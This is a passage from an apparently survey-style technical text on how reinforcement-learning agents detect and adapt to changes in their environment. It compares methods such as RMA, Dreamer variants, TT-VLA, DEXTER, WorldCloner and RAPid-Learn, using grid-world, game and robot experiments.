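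RMA's results are the most encouraging because the robot coped with surfaces unlike any in its simulator. Some of these surfaces may still have affected the robot in familiar ways. Sand and mud hold back a robot's legs, and a heavy load does too, in a different way. RMA estimates how the robot should adjust its movements without having to identify the cause, so experience with loads may have helped on sand. This explanation is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it. Their indoor tests used only five trials per condition. The robot has no camera, and it sometimes failed after a sudden drop or when several legs hit obstacles.

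The simulated tests of RMA also went slightly beyond the training ranges. Friction, for example, varied from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6.0 in testing. But Kumar and colleagues report only a single average for all the test settings, so the success rate could be much lower at the extremes.

The SCOUT result suggests that training needs to cover a range densely as well as widely. Li and colleagues divided the range of each hidden property into five parts and trained on the first, third and fifth. When they tested the robot on the missing parts, it needed about twice as many attempts to pick up the bar, even though these values lay between ones it had trained on. With sliding bricks, there was almost no difference. Even in the worst case, SCOUT needed slightly fewer attempts than a policy that had trained on the full range but couldn't adapt.

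AdA's failure to use a tool fits the pattern. The task required a relationship between objects that was extremely rare in XLand, and AdA could not work it out from further attempts, although it could do so on familiar kinds of task.

### The big world hypothesis

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts two views on whether training can make later adaptation unnecessary. One draws on the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), roughly the idea that different neural networks converge on the same model of reality as they improve. If so, an agent trained in enough simulated environments might learn the rules that generate the real world and need no further learning once deployed there.

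The opposing view is the big world hypothesis of Javed and Sutton (2024), which holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect this to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially. An agent that cannot represent the whole environment in its weights must keep deciding what to remember and what to forget, so it never finishes learning.

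AdA provides some support for the first view. It trained on a pool containing fewer than one in 10²⁹ of XLand's possible tasks, yet it adapted to most of the unseen ones. An agent evidently does not need to train on every situation if the situations are built from familiar parts. Adding variety by enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion still improved the scores of both networks compared, and the larger network gained more.

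But people built XLand from a limited set of objects and rules, and nobody has shown that the real world can be broken down the same way. A designer who widens the training distribution must also decide what to vary, and can easily miss something like the position of the coin in CoinRun.

The big world hypothesis is more an assumption than a finding. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes test environments in which the hypothesis would hold by design, so that a larger agent always does better and the best agent of any finite size never stops learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to give the hypothesis a firmer basis in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Earlier work usually imposed a limit on the agent's size, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. They argue instead that an agent is limited, whatever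 its capacity, because it is part of the environment.

Novelties can arise even if the big world hypothesis is false, because the hypothesis concerns what an agent can store, and a novelty requires only that training left something out. A much larger network would not have given the CoinRun agent any reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

Broad training therefore seems worthwhile when designers can list the likely changes and simulate them easily, as they can with friction and loads. It can make the remaining novelties rare, but designers can't measure how rare with tests drawn from the training generator, because those tests leave out the same changes. This matters more when a failure would do more harm and the agent has no other way to recover.

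An agent that adapts only through its memory also has trouble with changes that last. AdA's memory held about 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play, and the software cleared it before each new task. If a rule changed permanently, AdA would have to rediscover the change in every new task unless it updated its weights.

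## How do agents relearn from experience after a change?

An agent can also adapt to a lasting change by continuing to update its weights from new experience after deployment. How well this works depends on what experience the agent gathers, which of its parts it updates, and how it finds out whether an action was good. A simulator provides a reward after every action, but a deployed robot may have no instrument that measures success.

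### Exploring after the change

In the two-key world, an agent can't learn that the blue key opens the door until it tries that key. Reinforcement learning has many exploration methods, which make an agent try things other than its current favourite, but researchers designed most of them for tasks that stay the same. Balloch tested whether they also help after a novelty. He compared eleven agents: plain PPO, and PPO combined with each of ten exploration methods. The methods use three main ideas, and some combine them:

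- **Randomness.** NoisyNets adds random noise to the network's weights, which varies the agent's behaviour.
- **Variety.** RE3 gives the agent a bonus for reaching states unlike the ones it has visited before.
- **A second objective.** ICM gives a bonus when the agent fails to predict the effects of its own actions.

Balloch trained the agents until most runs had converged, then introduced one of five novelties. The table shows how many thousands of steps five of the agents needed to reach 95% of their best performance on the changed task. DIAYN, in the fourth row, combines randomness with variety.

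| Agent | Another key opens the door | Lava becomes deadly | Deadly lava replaces walls | A walker's thighs double in length | Lava becomes safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1,500 | 2,560 | 648 | 3,400 | 20.5 |
| NoisyNets | 965 | 963 | 588 | 1,690 | 75.8 |
| RE3 | 1,210 | 896 | 414 | 4,320 | 20.5 |
| DIAYN | 1,520 | 3,650 | 543 | 1,660 | 58.0 |
| ICM | 1,570 | 7,580 | 769 | 4,180 | 20.5 |

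NoisyNets needed about a third fewer steps than plain PPO to adapt to the key swap, and it also adapted faster to three of the other novelties. RE3 adapted faster than PPO to the key swap and to both changes that made lava an obstacle. Balloch concludes that randomness and variety help most, although methods of these kinds learned the original task more slowly. He suggests that randomness works well for the walker because noise leads it to try movements close to its old ones, and longer thighs require only slightly different movements. In the key swap, however, no small variation on fetching the yellow key will open the door.

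The two novelties in which lava becomes an obstacle are barriers. Balloch says that barriers greatly reduced the differences between methods, but his figures only partly support this. When lava replaced walls, the slowest method took less than twice as long as the fastest, and some results varied so much between runs that the ranking means little. But when existing lava became deadly, ICM took more than eight times as long as RE3. His explanation for the limits of exploration is still plausible. The more the new solution differs from the old one, the less the agent can reuse, and in the extreme case it is learning a new task from scratch.

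These averages cover only runs that converged on both tasks. In the safe-lava column, six of the eleven agents have the same average, 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. This was probably the first time the software measured performance after the change, and the agents' old route already kept them above the 95% threshold, so they probably had nothing to regain. Plain PPO had a Tr-AUC of 0.97 on this task, so its scores before and after the change were both close to the maximum of 1.

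DIAYN took almost three times as long, but Balloch singles it out for doing well at finding the shortcut. NoisyNets took even longer and didn't find the shortcut reliably. The number of steps therefore doesn't indicate how well a method adapts here.

### Correcting a policy only where it fails

Even NoisyNets needed almost a million steps to replace one learned behavior, and ordinary training can make a network forget skills that still work. NAPPING, the method that did well in the *NovPhy* tests, instead leaves the trained network unchanged and overrides its choices where they no longer work. Xue, Nikonova and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning* and compare it to adjusting to weakened brakes, when a driver must brake earlier but has no reason to relearn how to steer.

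The method works as follows:

1. The original policy acts in the changed environment. At each step, the software records the network's internal representation of the situation, which is the list of numbers from which it chooses an action.
2. A formula written by the designer scores the result of the action.
3. If the score is too low, the software creates a region around that situation. The region includes other situations with similar representations.
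4. The agent tries different actions in that region until it finds one that works, and keeps that action as a rule. Outside such regions, the original policy remains in control.

A rule might make the agent brake when a slow car is far ahead, where it would previously have accelerated. The agent can therefore correct its behaviour in many similar situations after one failure. This helps explain NAPPING's success in *NovPhy*.

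In practice, NAPPING depends on the representations the network learned before the change, although Xue and colleagues say the method makes no assumptions about the kind of novelty an agent will meet. If the network has learned to ignore something that now matters, it may represent two situations the same way even though they now require different actions, and NAPPING could not separate them.

The method also scores one action at a time. This suits braking, where the effect of a mistake appears quickly. In the two-key world, the agent discovers its mistake at the door, but it has to correct its much earlier decision to head for the yellow key. A score for each step would help only if the designer found a way to penalise that decision.

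### Updating a world model

A small change in the environment can require a very different policy. An agent with a world model may have an advantage here, because once it has learned the few facts that changed, it can work out a new policy by practising inside its model, without taking more steps in the real environment.

Dreamer does this by repeating four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores its observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer.
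2. It draws sequences from the buffer at random and trains the world model to predict what happened next, including the reward.
3. Starting from situations in those sequences, the model imagines what would follow if the agent acted on its current policy.
4. The actor and the critic train on this imagined experience.

Old data cause little trouble while the environment stays the same. The policy may have changed since the agent collected them, but the imagined actions come from the current policy, and the environment still responds to any action the same way.

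After a novelty, some of the stored responses are wrong. Suppose the buffer contains 990 occasions when the yellow key opened the door and 10 later ones when it failed. If Dreamer draws from them at random, its model will learn that the key works 99% of the time, and the imagined practice will keep rewarding the agent for fetching it. The agent would have to fail another 980 times before its failures equalled its old successes.

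The buffer also holds little data about places the agent rarely visits. A well-trained agent mostly follows its best route, so its model may be inaccurate elsewhere. If a novelty blocks that route, the agent needs accurate predictions for the places where it has the least data.

Balloch's response is Dual Objective Priority Sampling (DOPS), which chooses different stored experience for each part of Dreamer. For the world model, it uses a formula from an earlier method called Curious Replay:

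priority = cβⁿ + (L + ε)^α

where n is the number of times the model has already trained on a piece of experience, L is the size of the model's latest prediction error on it, and the other symbols are constants. If β is 0.5, the first term halves with every use, so recent experience gets most of the attention. The second term favours experience that the model predicts badly.

The critic trains on imagined experience that starts from sequences where its estimates of future reward were furthest off, while the actor trains on imagined experience that starts from sequences where those errors were small. The actor relies on the critic to judge its actions, so large errors in the critic's estimates could teach it to choose worse actions.

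Balloch tested DOPS on a simulated walker whose thighs grew from 0.175 to 0.3 metres, and on the reverse change, with five runs of each method. He reports that DOPS outperformed both standard Dreamer and Curious Replay in NovGrid and on robot control.

DOPS keeps old data but reduces its influence. As the model learns to expect the yellow key to fail, the old successes may become some of the outcomes it predicts worst. When it next draws one of them, the second term would raise that memory's priority. But Balloch sees a benefit in mixing old experience with new, because a sudden switch to unfamiliar data can cause forgetting. Ideally the agent would discard only its false memories about the door, but to do that it would have to know what had changed.

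### Relearning to drive

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) retrain the agent without any experience from before the change. Their system uses DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. When its prediction errors or rewards become abnormal, it starts retraining the world model and policy from their existing weights while the robot keeps working. Retraining stops when the system's performance, prediction errors and internal training measures have settled.

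They tested the system on two simulated robots and a real model car, one tenth the size of a full-sized one.

| Robot | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-legged walker | One joint, chosen at random, loses half its gear ratio | Close to normal in under 10,000 steps (2 minutes of simulated time) |
| Simulated four-legged robot | The motors in one hind leg keep a third of their speed | Stable walking after about 5,000 steps (4 minutes) |
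| Model car | The policy moves from a simulator to the real car | Stable driving after about 10,000 steps (8 minutes), and a reward close to the simulated level after 40,000 (33 minutes) |
| Model car | The researchers put socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps |

Before it adapted to the real track, the car drove jerkily and crashed into the walls. When socks reduced its grip, its reward fell by about 20% because it sometimes slipped and spun on corners. It learned to drive a little more slowly, which stopped the slipping but left its reward slightly below the earlier level. That may be the best it could do, since less grip makes fast cornering harder.

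These recoveries took far fewer steps than Balloch's PPO agents needed, but the changes and recovery criteria differed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the world model. Domberg and Schildbach did not test a version that kept the old data, so the benefit of discarding it is unknown. One run with the four-legged robot never settled, and the system eventually ended the attempt.

They conclude that adaptation takes longer in proportion to the size of the change. This seems likely as a rough tendency, but the main evidence is two changes to one car, and they had no separate measure of the size of each change. The order may also have mattered, because the car had already learned to drive on the real track before the socks were added.

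### Learning without a reward signal

The model car could calculate its own reward because the reward depended only on speed and collisions. This is much harder for many tasks, such as tidying a kitchen, where a robot has no simple sensor for tidiness. An agent without a reward can still compare an action's predicted effect with its actual effect.

*JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to update a world model during deployment. The model has an encoder, which turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates how actions will change those numbers. To choose actions, the agent also needs a measure of how good an outcome is, so a third network, trained before deployment, estimates from the encoded image how well the task is going.

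After the change, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It imagines 256 possible sequences of actions and uses the third network to score the predicted outcomes. It then generates new sequences similar to the 32 best, going through six rounds in all.
2. It carries out the first five actions of the best plan.
3. It compares its predictions with the encoded images it has received, and adjusts the predictor to reduce the error. The encoder and the scoring network stay fixed.

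Zhang and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with two changes to the dynamics in each. Some changes rotated the direction of the agent's actions, and another delayed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unadapted agent scored 0.27 on average, while the adapting agent reached an average of 0.68 within 500 episodes. The 0.68 slightly overstates performance because it uses the best of ten evaluations for each change, but the adapting agent's average over the whole period was still 0.57. On test sequences from the changed environments, the adapting agent's prediction error fell by 83% on average.

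A PPO agent that kept receiving the true reward did worse on all eight changes. In one version of a two-room task, the agent never left the first room in one of its three runs, so it never reached the reward and having one was little use.

The adapting agent also benefited from keeping what it had learned from one episode to the next. In a controlled comparison, a version that kept its updates reached 0.73, while one that made the same number of updates but returned to its original predictor after every episode reached 0.29.

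The experiments changed only the effects of actions, not the goal or the environment's appearance. A new goal would make the fixed scoring network wrong, and further training on prediction would not fix it. The agent also always follows the plan it expects to score best, so it could miss a new shortcut, as Dreamer did when the lava became safe.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the missing reward with an estimate of progress. They worked with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In their method, TT-VLA, a second pretrained model watches the robot and estimates how much of the task it has completed, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward for each step is the change in that estimate:

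rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

TT-VLA adapts within a single attempt at a task, which provides too little data to train the critic that PPO normally uses. Liu and colleagues also show that an ideal critic would leave nothing to learn from. Suppose that the critic's estimate of future reward is always the progress that remains, 1 − p. Without discounting, PPO would judge an action by adding the reward to the progress that remains afterwards and subtracting the progress that remained before:

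(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + (1 − pₜ) − (1 − pₜ₋₁) = 0

TT-VLA has no critic, because a critic would make every action seem exactly as good as expected, even an action that undid earlier progress. Instead, it reinforces each action according to the immediate progress that action makes.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on four models and 15 simulated tasks, all of which involved moving objects into or onto containers. They grouped the tasks by whether the positions, the scene's appearance, or the objects and instructions had changed. Average success in these groups rose by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points. The gains were larger on some tasks. For example, when the object jumped to a new place during the attempt, success for one model, OpenVLA, rose from 36% to 43%.

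Chance can easily produce a difference of a few points with 240 attempts at each task, so most of the individual gains are weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, since success rose in 56 of the 60 model-task combinations and fell in none. OpenVLA also improved on a real robot, but that test included only ten attempts at each of nine tasks.

Other replacements for reward worked less well. One method, designed for language models, updates the network to make the written instruction more predictable. Another rewards an action if it matches the majority of the model's suggestions. When the robot faced an unfamiliar table, OpenVLA succeeded in about 55% of attempts without adaptation, 57% with TT-VLA, 52% or 53% with the first method and 51% with the second. These differences are also small, but neither the predictability of the instruction nor agreement among suggestions depends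 much on whether an action helps.

TT-VLA's focus on immediate progress would be a disadvantage in the two-key world. To recover, the agent has to turn away from the door, put down the yellow key and fetch the blue one. Even a reliable progress estimator might score the first steps as lost progress, and TT-VLA would then discourage them. The estimator may also be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

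SCOUT, the robot-arm method that corrects its belief after each attempt, also learns from prediction errors, which carry more information about a failure than a low reward does. Li and colleagues make each correction in small steps. Five steps took about a twentieth of a second and gave the robot a 97% success rate with ambiguous doors, compared with 83% for a single step. To push a real uneven bar, the robot needed 2.1 to 3.7 attempts on average, compared with 4.6 to 6.1 without adaptation.

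SCOUT adapts this quickly because it was trained to turn prediction errors into better actions. Its training data contained deliberate mistakes alongside correct actions, which Li and colleagues obtained from a simulator with access to each object's hidden properties. Domberg and Schildbach's robots and the JEPA-TTT agent were not trained this way.

### Experience, risk and old skills

The methods make different demands on a deployed agent.

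| Method | Experience after the change | Learning signal | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with NoisyNets | 965,000 steps for the key swap | True reward | Training may overwrite them |
| NAPPING | 40 Angry Birds tasks for a large gain | The designer's scoring formula | The original policy stays intact |
| DreamerV3 on the model car | 10,000 to 40,000 steps | True reward | No attempt to keep them |
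| JEPA-TTT | 25,000 or 150,000 steps, depending on the task | Prediction error, with a fixed network to score outcomes | The predictor changes, and the effect on old skills is unknown |
| TT-VLA | Up to 160 steps | Estimated progress | Each attempt starts from the original model |
| SCOUT | About 2 to 4 attempts at moving a real bar | Prediction error | The weights stay fixed |

The tasks and improvements in the table differ too much to rank the methods. TT-VLA works within a single attempt but adds only a few percentage points. SCOUT is fast and effective, but it trained on variations of the property it later had to work out. DreamerV3 needed more experience, but it could adapt to damage and loss of grip without having trained on them.

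The amount of experience an agent needs matters more when its mistakes can do serious damage. Domberg and Schildbach point out that reinforcement learning must usually make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, which often rules it out for real robots. Hitting a wall does far more harm with a full-sized car than with a model one. They suggest adding a separate controller that blocks dangerous actions, but it must identify those actions accurately, and the novelty may have changed which ones are dangerous.

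Methods that need no reward are not necessarily safer. A robot may have to drop a bar to learn that the bar is unbalanced. The random behaviour that helps an agent discover a new solution can also put it in danger. NAPPING tries new actions only in situations where the old policy already fails. This should limit the damage, but an untested action could still be worse than the one it replaces.

How long an agent should keep experimenting depends on its circumstances. In Domberg and Schildbach's example, an inspection robot with a damaged joint needs to learn only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic. A rover stuck on another planet has nobody to repair it, so it may be right to keep experimenting even at the risk of further damage.

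Domberg and Schildbach deliberately do nothing to preserve old skills. They argue that a car that kept training on its experience with good tyres might go on taking corners too fast. This makes sense if the change is permanent. But if someone takes the socks off the tyres, the car will drive more slowly than necessary until it relearns. With other changes, an outdated habit could be dangerous.

One solution is to keep several models. Domberg and Schildbach describe an early system by da Silva and colleagues that had a separate predictor and policy for each environment. When none of its predictors was accurate enough, it created a new pair. This protected the old skills, but the system had to train each new pair from scratch. Starting from a copy of an existing pair would let the agent reuse what was still true, but it would have to store another model for every change.

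## How do agents detect a change and repair an explicit model of the world?

A neural network stores information across shared weights, so learning one new fact can disturb many others. Some agents instead keep an explicit model, a list of separate statements about what each action does. After a change, such an agent first has to detect that its predictions are failing. It can then correct the statements that have become false and leave the rest alone.

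### Noticing that predictions have failed

The usual way to detect a change is to predict the result of each action and measure the error. One large error proves little in a noisy environment, so a detector also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, used a rule called CUSUM, which accumulates evidence over time. The detector gives each step an anomaly score, A, and keeps a running total, S:

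Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Ā is the average score in normal conditions. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold.

Suppose the average score is 0.2 in normal conditions and 0.5 after a novelty. After the novelty, the total grows by about 0.3 per step, so a threshold of 3 gives an alarm after about 10 steps and a threshold of 6 after about 20. The higher threshold is less likely to be reached by a chance run of high scores in normal conditions. Nasvytis and colleagues chose a threshold that only 1% of normal episodes would exceed. Even at that rate, an agent has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 normal episodes.

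They compared two main ways of computing the score. PEDM, the leading method at the time, trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and scores each step by their prediction error. DEXTER, their own method, takes the last 10 observations and computes statistics such as the number of peaks and how closely each value follows earlier ones. It then scores how unusual these statistics are compared with those from training.

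The agents in their new tests had trained with random noise. The anomaly made each noise value depend on an earlier one, without making the noise larger. This resembles dust on a camera lens, which causes a persistent error instead of random ones. PEDM did only slightly better than chance on average, while DEXTER was the best of four methods in 28 of 30 tests on simulated control problems. The evaluation also included older tests, with changes such as an outside force. The table shows the average number of steps before the alarm for some of the new and older tests. A missed change counts as a full episode, or about 200 steps.

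| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: noise in the observations becomes correlated | 133 | 13 |
| CartPole: noise in the physics becomes correlated | 53 | 18 |
| Robot arm: noise in the physics becomes correlated | 201 | 194 |
| CartPole: weak outside force | 127 | 48 |
| CartPole: strong outside force | 1 | 200 |
| Robot arm: strong outside force | 201 | 55 |

PEDM detected severe changes to CartPole almost immediately because these changes caused large errors in individual predictions. DEXTER was better at detecting weak, persistent changes, but it needs several observations to identify a pattern. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

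The last row shows that scoring steps accurately isn't enough to detect a change in time. With the robot arm, PEDM scored a changed step higher than a normal one 98% of the time, yet the alarm hardly ever went off before the episode ended, perhaps because the threshold was too high. Two statistical change detectors, by contrast, usually raised the alarm within the first few steps of an episode, whether or not anything had changed yet.

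### Correcting a rule after the key swap

An alarm tells an agent that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built an agent called WorldCloner that uses the failed prediction itself to correct its model. A neural policy trained with PPO chooses the actions, and a separate set of learned rules predicts their effects. In the two-key world, one of these rules is roughly:

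*If the agent is at the locked door with the yellow key and tries to unlock it, the door becomes unlocked.*

A rule's conditions consist of a range for each number, such as the agent's position, and a set of allowed values for each category, such as colour. WorldCloner starts with no rules and learns from each action in one of four ways:

1. If a rule correctly predicted the effect, WorldCloner leaves it alone.
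2. If no rule fits, it creates one that covers only the exact situation it has just seen.
3. If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions are too narrow, it relaxes them. For example, after the agent has stepped forward from columns 2 and 5, the rule also covers columns 3 and 4.
4. If a rule's conditions fit but its effect is wrong, it splits the conditions so that they no longer cover that situation. This happens when the agent first walks into a wall.

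Relaxing the conditions lets WorldCloner generalise from few examples. In an empty grid world, its predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps.

After training, WorldCloner stops updating its rules and policy until it detects a novelty, usually because the same rule has failed twice in a row. Balloch tried several limits and chose two failures as a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. A less predictable world might need a higher limit. If a working key jammed on one attempt in ten, two attempts in a row would both fail by chance 1% of the time.

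When the experimenter swaps the keys, the following happens:

1. The agent takes the yellow key to the door and fails to open it. After repeated failures, WorldCloner turns learning back on.
2. It splits the old rule. The rule covered only this situation, so nothing remains of it and WorldCloner deletes it. A new rule states that trying to unlock the door with the yellow key has no effect.
3. The policy trains on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience. In the corrected model the door never opens, so the policy learns that standing there with the yellow key is worth little, and the agent begins to try other things.
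4. Eventually the agent tries the blue key. One success is enough to create a rule for it, and the policy can then practise the whole new route in imagination.

The corrected model speeds up the third step, but the agent cannot use it to choose the blue key, because no rule connects that key with the door until the agent has tried the key there.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, a version of Dreamer. Neither baseline had a novelty detector, so both kept learning throughout. The table shows how much real experience and how many policy updates (both in millions) each agent needed to reach 95% of its final performance.

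| Change | Measure | PPO | Dreamer | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Real steps | 2.25 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| | Policy updates | 2.25 | 382 | 1.63 |
| Lava becomes safe | Real steps | 0.139 | Never adapted | 0.083 |
| | Policy updates | 0.139 | Never adapted | 0.138 |
| Lava becomes deadly | Real steps | 2.08 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| | Policy updates | 2.08 | 756 | 1.78 |

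Dreamer adapted first to the key swap. Balloch and colleagues call its lead slight, but it needed 46% fewer real steps than WorldCloner. It needed more than 230 times as many policy updates, though, because it trains its policy only on imagined experience. Dreamer would therefore suit a robot whose mistakes are expensive, while WorldCloner would suit one with little computing power on board. When the lava became deadly, Dreamer and WorldCloner needed almost the same amount of real experience, about half as much as PPO.

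Dreamer never found the shortcut across the safe lava, even after 2.5 million steps. WorldCloner found it with 40% less real experience than PPO, although both took more than 25,000 steps to react at all. An explicit model gives an agent no special advantage in noticing a shortcut, since WorldCloner's rules also described the lava as deadly until the agent happened to step on it, which its policy was random enough to allow. WorldCloner used almost exactly as many policy updates as PPO, so it apparently needed less real experience because it replaced some of it with imagined practice, not because it learned more from each update.

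Every agent that adapted ended close to the maximum score. The adaptation speeds are less certain because they are averages over three runs, and Dreamer's and WorldCloner's runs varied widely on the key swap and the deadly lava. WorldCloner also had better information than the others because its rule learner received a structured description of the grid, including each object's colour and whether the door was locked. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from the rules themselves.

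WorldCloner needs very few observations to correct a rule, but it took almost a million steps to recover from the key swap. Most of the delay came from finding the blue key and retraining the neural policy. Training on more imagined experience did not solve this, since the agent no longer recovered fully when Balloch and colleagues raised the imagined share above 40%.

### Agents that plan with their model

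A planning agent searches for a sequence of actions that its model predicts will reach the goal. If the model changes, the agent searches again and doesn't need to retrain a policy. Planning researchers describe each action with an operator, which lists the conditions the action requires and the effects it should have.

Holder and colleagues describe three systems, built by SAIL-ON teams, that plan in this way. The systems differ mainly in what they repair when a plan goes wrong.

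HYDRA (Mohan et al., 2024) repairs the model it plans with. It monitors its own behaviour, detects when observations diverge from its predictions, and searches for changes to the model that would make the two match again. If birds in Angry Birds began to land short, for instance, a system of this kind could search for a strength of gravity that reproduced their flights, then plan its next shot with that value. Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in Angry Birds, PolyCraft, and a three-dimensional version of CartPole.

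Coltrane, by Loyall and colleagues (2025), repairs both its model and its method of searching for plans. Its model is a computer program that can include chance events, and it looks for the smallest change to the program that explains its observations. In Monopoly, it might change the rent on one property and leave the other rules alone. Preferring small changes helps preserve knowledge that is still correct, although a large novelty may not have a small explanation. Coltrane then plans by sampling possible sequences of moves. Its old rules of thumb for judging a position may be wrong in the changed game, so it also searches for new ones. Loyall and colleagues demonstrated it in Monopoly and ViZDoom, and designed it to keep improving as it receives more observations.

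In 2024, Goel and colleagues at Tufts University published an architecture that combines planning with reinforcement learning, computer vision and reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. A failed expectation triggers both detection and adaptation. They tested the architecture extensively in PolyCraft.

Goel, Shukla and colleagues, in *RAPid-Learn*, give a detailed account of a related Tufts method. RAPid-Learn doesn't correct the description of a failed operator. It keeps the original plan and learns a new way to get past the step that failed. In their test world, the agent has to gather materials and craft a pogo stick. It proceeds as follows:

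1. The agent makes a plan and checks after each operator that the expected effects have occurred. If they haven't, it has reached an impasse.
2. It starts a reinforcement learner for that step alone. The learner earns 1,000 points for reaching a state that achieves the effects of the failed operator, or of a suitable later one, and from which the planner can still finish the task. It loses 350 points if it achieves those effects but has used up something essential, so that no plan remains. Every other step costs 1 point.
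3. When the learner succeeds reliably, the agent stores the new behaviour and returns to its plan. It uses the same behaviour whenever that operator fails again.

The agent can also use its knowledge to guide exploration. Because it assumes that the novelty caused the impasse, it favours new actions and the action that failed, and it sometimes begins by walking to a new object.

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two reinforcement learners that kept training from their old weights. The table includes the faster of the two, a guided version of RAPid-Learn, and a version of RAPid-Learn that explores in the ordinary way. Each cell shows the average number of steps needed to adapt, then the success rate after adapting.

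| Change | RAPid-Learn, ordinary exploration | RAPid-Learn, guided exploration | Retrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must find an axe to break trees | 1,490 (84%) | 2,350 (95%) | 98,000 (90%) |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 5,120 (98%) | 8,610 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) |
| Both changes at once, with the axe and water already in hand | 6,930 (98%) | 4,020 (97%) | 176,000 (93%) |
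| The agent can only scrape planks from trees, not cut logs | 1,720 (96%) | 6,820 (86%) | 68,600 (93%) |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 37,300 (91%) | 28,500 (95%) | Never adapted |

Where the retrained learner adapted, it needed 25 to 66 times as many steps as RAPid-Learn with ordinary exploration, because it had to adjust one policy that covered the whole task. RAPid-Learn had to learn only the missing part, since its planner could already handle the rest. The rubber tree was harder because it caused two failures. Once the agent had learned to extract the rubber, its plan required it to break the tree, which was no longer possible.

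The evidence is weaker for guided exploration, which was faster in two of the five tests and slower in three. On the rubber tree, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

RAPid-Learn responds only when a plan fails, so it would not detect a shortcut. It assumes that the goal stays the same and that the planner can still find a plan.

### Why better detection did not ensure better adaptation

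These agents adapt in response to failed predictions, but Holder and colleagues found in SAIL-ON that adaptation did not directly depend on accurate detection. Characterising a novelty did not significantly improve adaptation either.

This is partly because some agents were robust and performed well without detecting the novelty. Others can adapt without identifying a change in the world. Dreamer had no novelty detector, yet it recovered from the key swap before WorldCloner did. RAPid-Learn needs only to detect that an operator has failed, which may be due to a novelty or to a mistake in its original model.

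Good detection can also be irrelevant to performance. An agent earns full marks for reporting a new colour on the Monopoly board, but the report doesn't help it win. When a change does matter, noticing it may be easier than working out how to respond. An agent in the two-key world could recognise the problem at the first locked door and still spend most of its time searching for a solution. Looking for novelties also takes time and computing power, and Holder and colleagues conclude that agents must balance this against the benefit of using what they find.

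The finding on characterisation may partly reflect the kind of description SAIL-ON required. In the final phase, agents had to describe each novelty using the programme's hierarchy, in a language the agent teams and evaluators had agreed on. A correct report that "interactions" had changed would do little to help an agent choose its next move. HYDRA and Coltrane need more specific knowledge, such as a new value for gravity or a corrected rule, which a successful repair of the model already contains. So SAIL-ON's result doesn't imply that knowing exactly what has changed is useless.

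Detection remains essential for agents that learn only after an alarm. If WorldCloner misses a novelty, neither its rules nor its policy will change. A fast and reliable detector can also be useful when an agent has no way to adapt, even if it contributes nothing to later performance. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road when conditions become unfamiliar.

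### The hand-made vocabulary

All of these agents rely on a vocabulary that people chose, so one could object that the designers have already solved much of the problem. WorldCloner's rule learner receives the type, colour and position of each object, the direction the agent faces, what it carries, and whether the door is locked. To represent the key swap, it only has to replace "yellow" with "blue". If the designers had left out colour, the agent would find that a "key" sometimes opened the door and sometimes didn't. It could record how often each happened, but it couldn't learn the right rule from any amount of experience.

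Planning vocabularies can be even narrower. The sample vocabulary that Goel and colleagues give for NovelGym has terms for which kinds of object are breakable, how many of each exist, and whether the agent is holding or facing one. It has no term for fire, so if the crafting table were burning, an agent limited to this vocabulary could register that crafting had failed but could not represent the reason.

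One reply is that a vocabulary can include the features needed to describe a change that nobody foresaw. WorldCloner's features came from standard grid-world software, and the same features worked for the key swap and both lava tests. This evidence is limited, because Balloch and several co-authors worked on both WorldCloner and NovGrid, which supplied the novelties. SAIL-ON is better evidence because agent designers had to choose their vocabularies without knowing what would change. They did know the domains, though, and a person who knows Monopoly can guess that prices and rents might matter.

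RAPid-Learn shows that an agent can learn a behaviour its planner has no terms to describe. To get rubber from the new tree, the agent had to stand one block away and place a tap in between. The planner had no term for "one block away", but the reinforcement learner found the right movements from sensor readings. Goel and colleagues had not yet found a way to turn such a behaviour into an operator, so the planner could use it to replace the failed step but could not reason about it in other plans. The sensor also relied on the designers' vocabulary. It measured the distance to each type of object on a fixed list of every type that could appear, so the list had to include the rubber tree before the agent ever met one.

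A neural network that reads pixels has no such list, but it can also miss a change in colour if its training taught it to ignore colour. Further training may teach the network to use colour, because that information is still in the image. WorldCloner's rule learner cannot recover a feature that its designers omitted.

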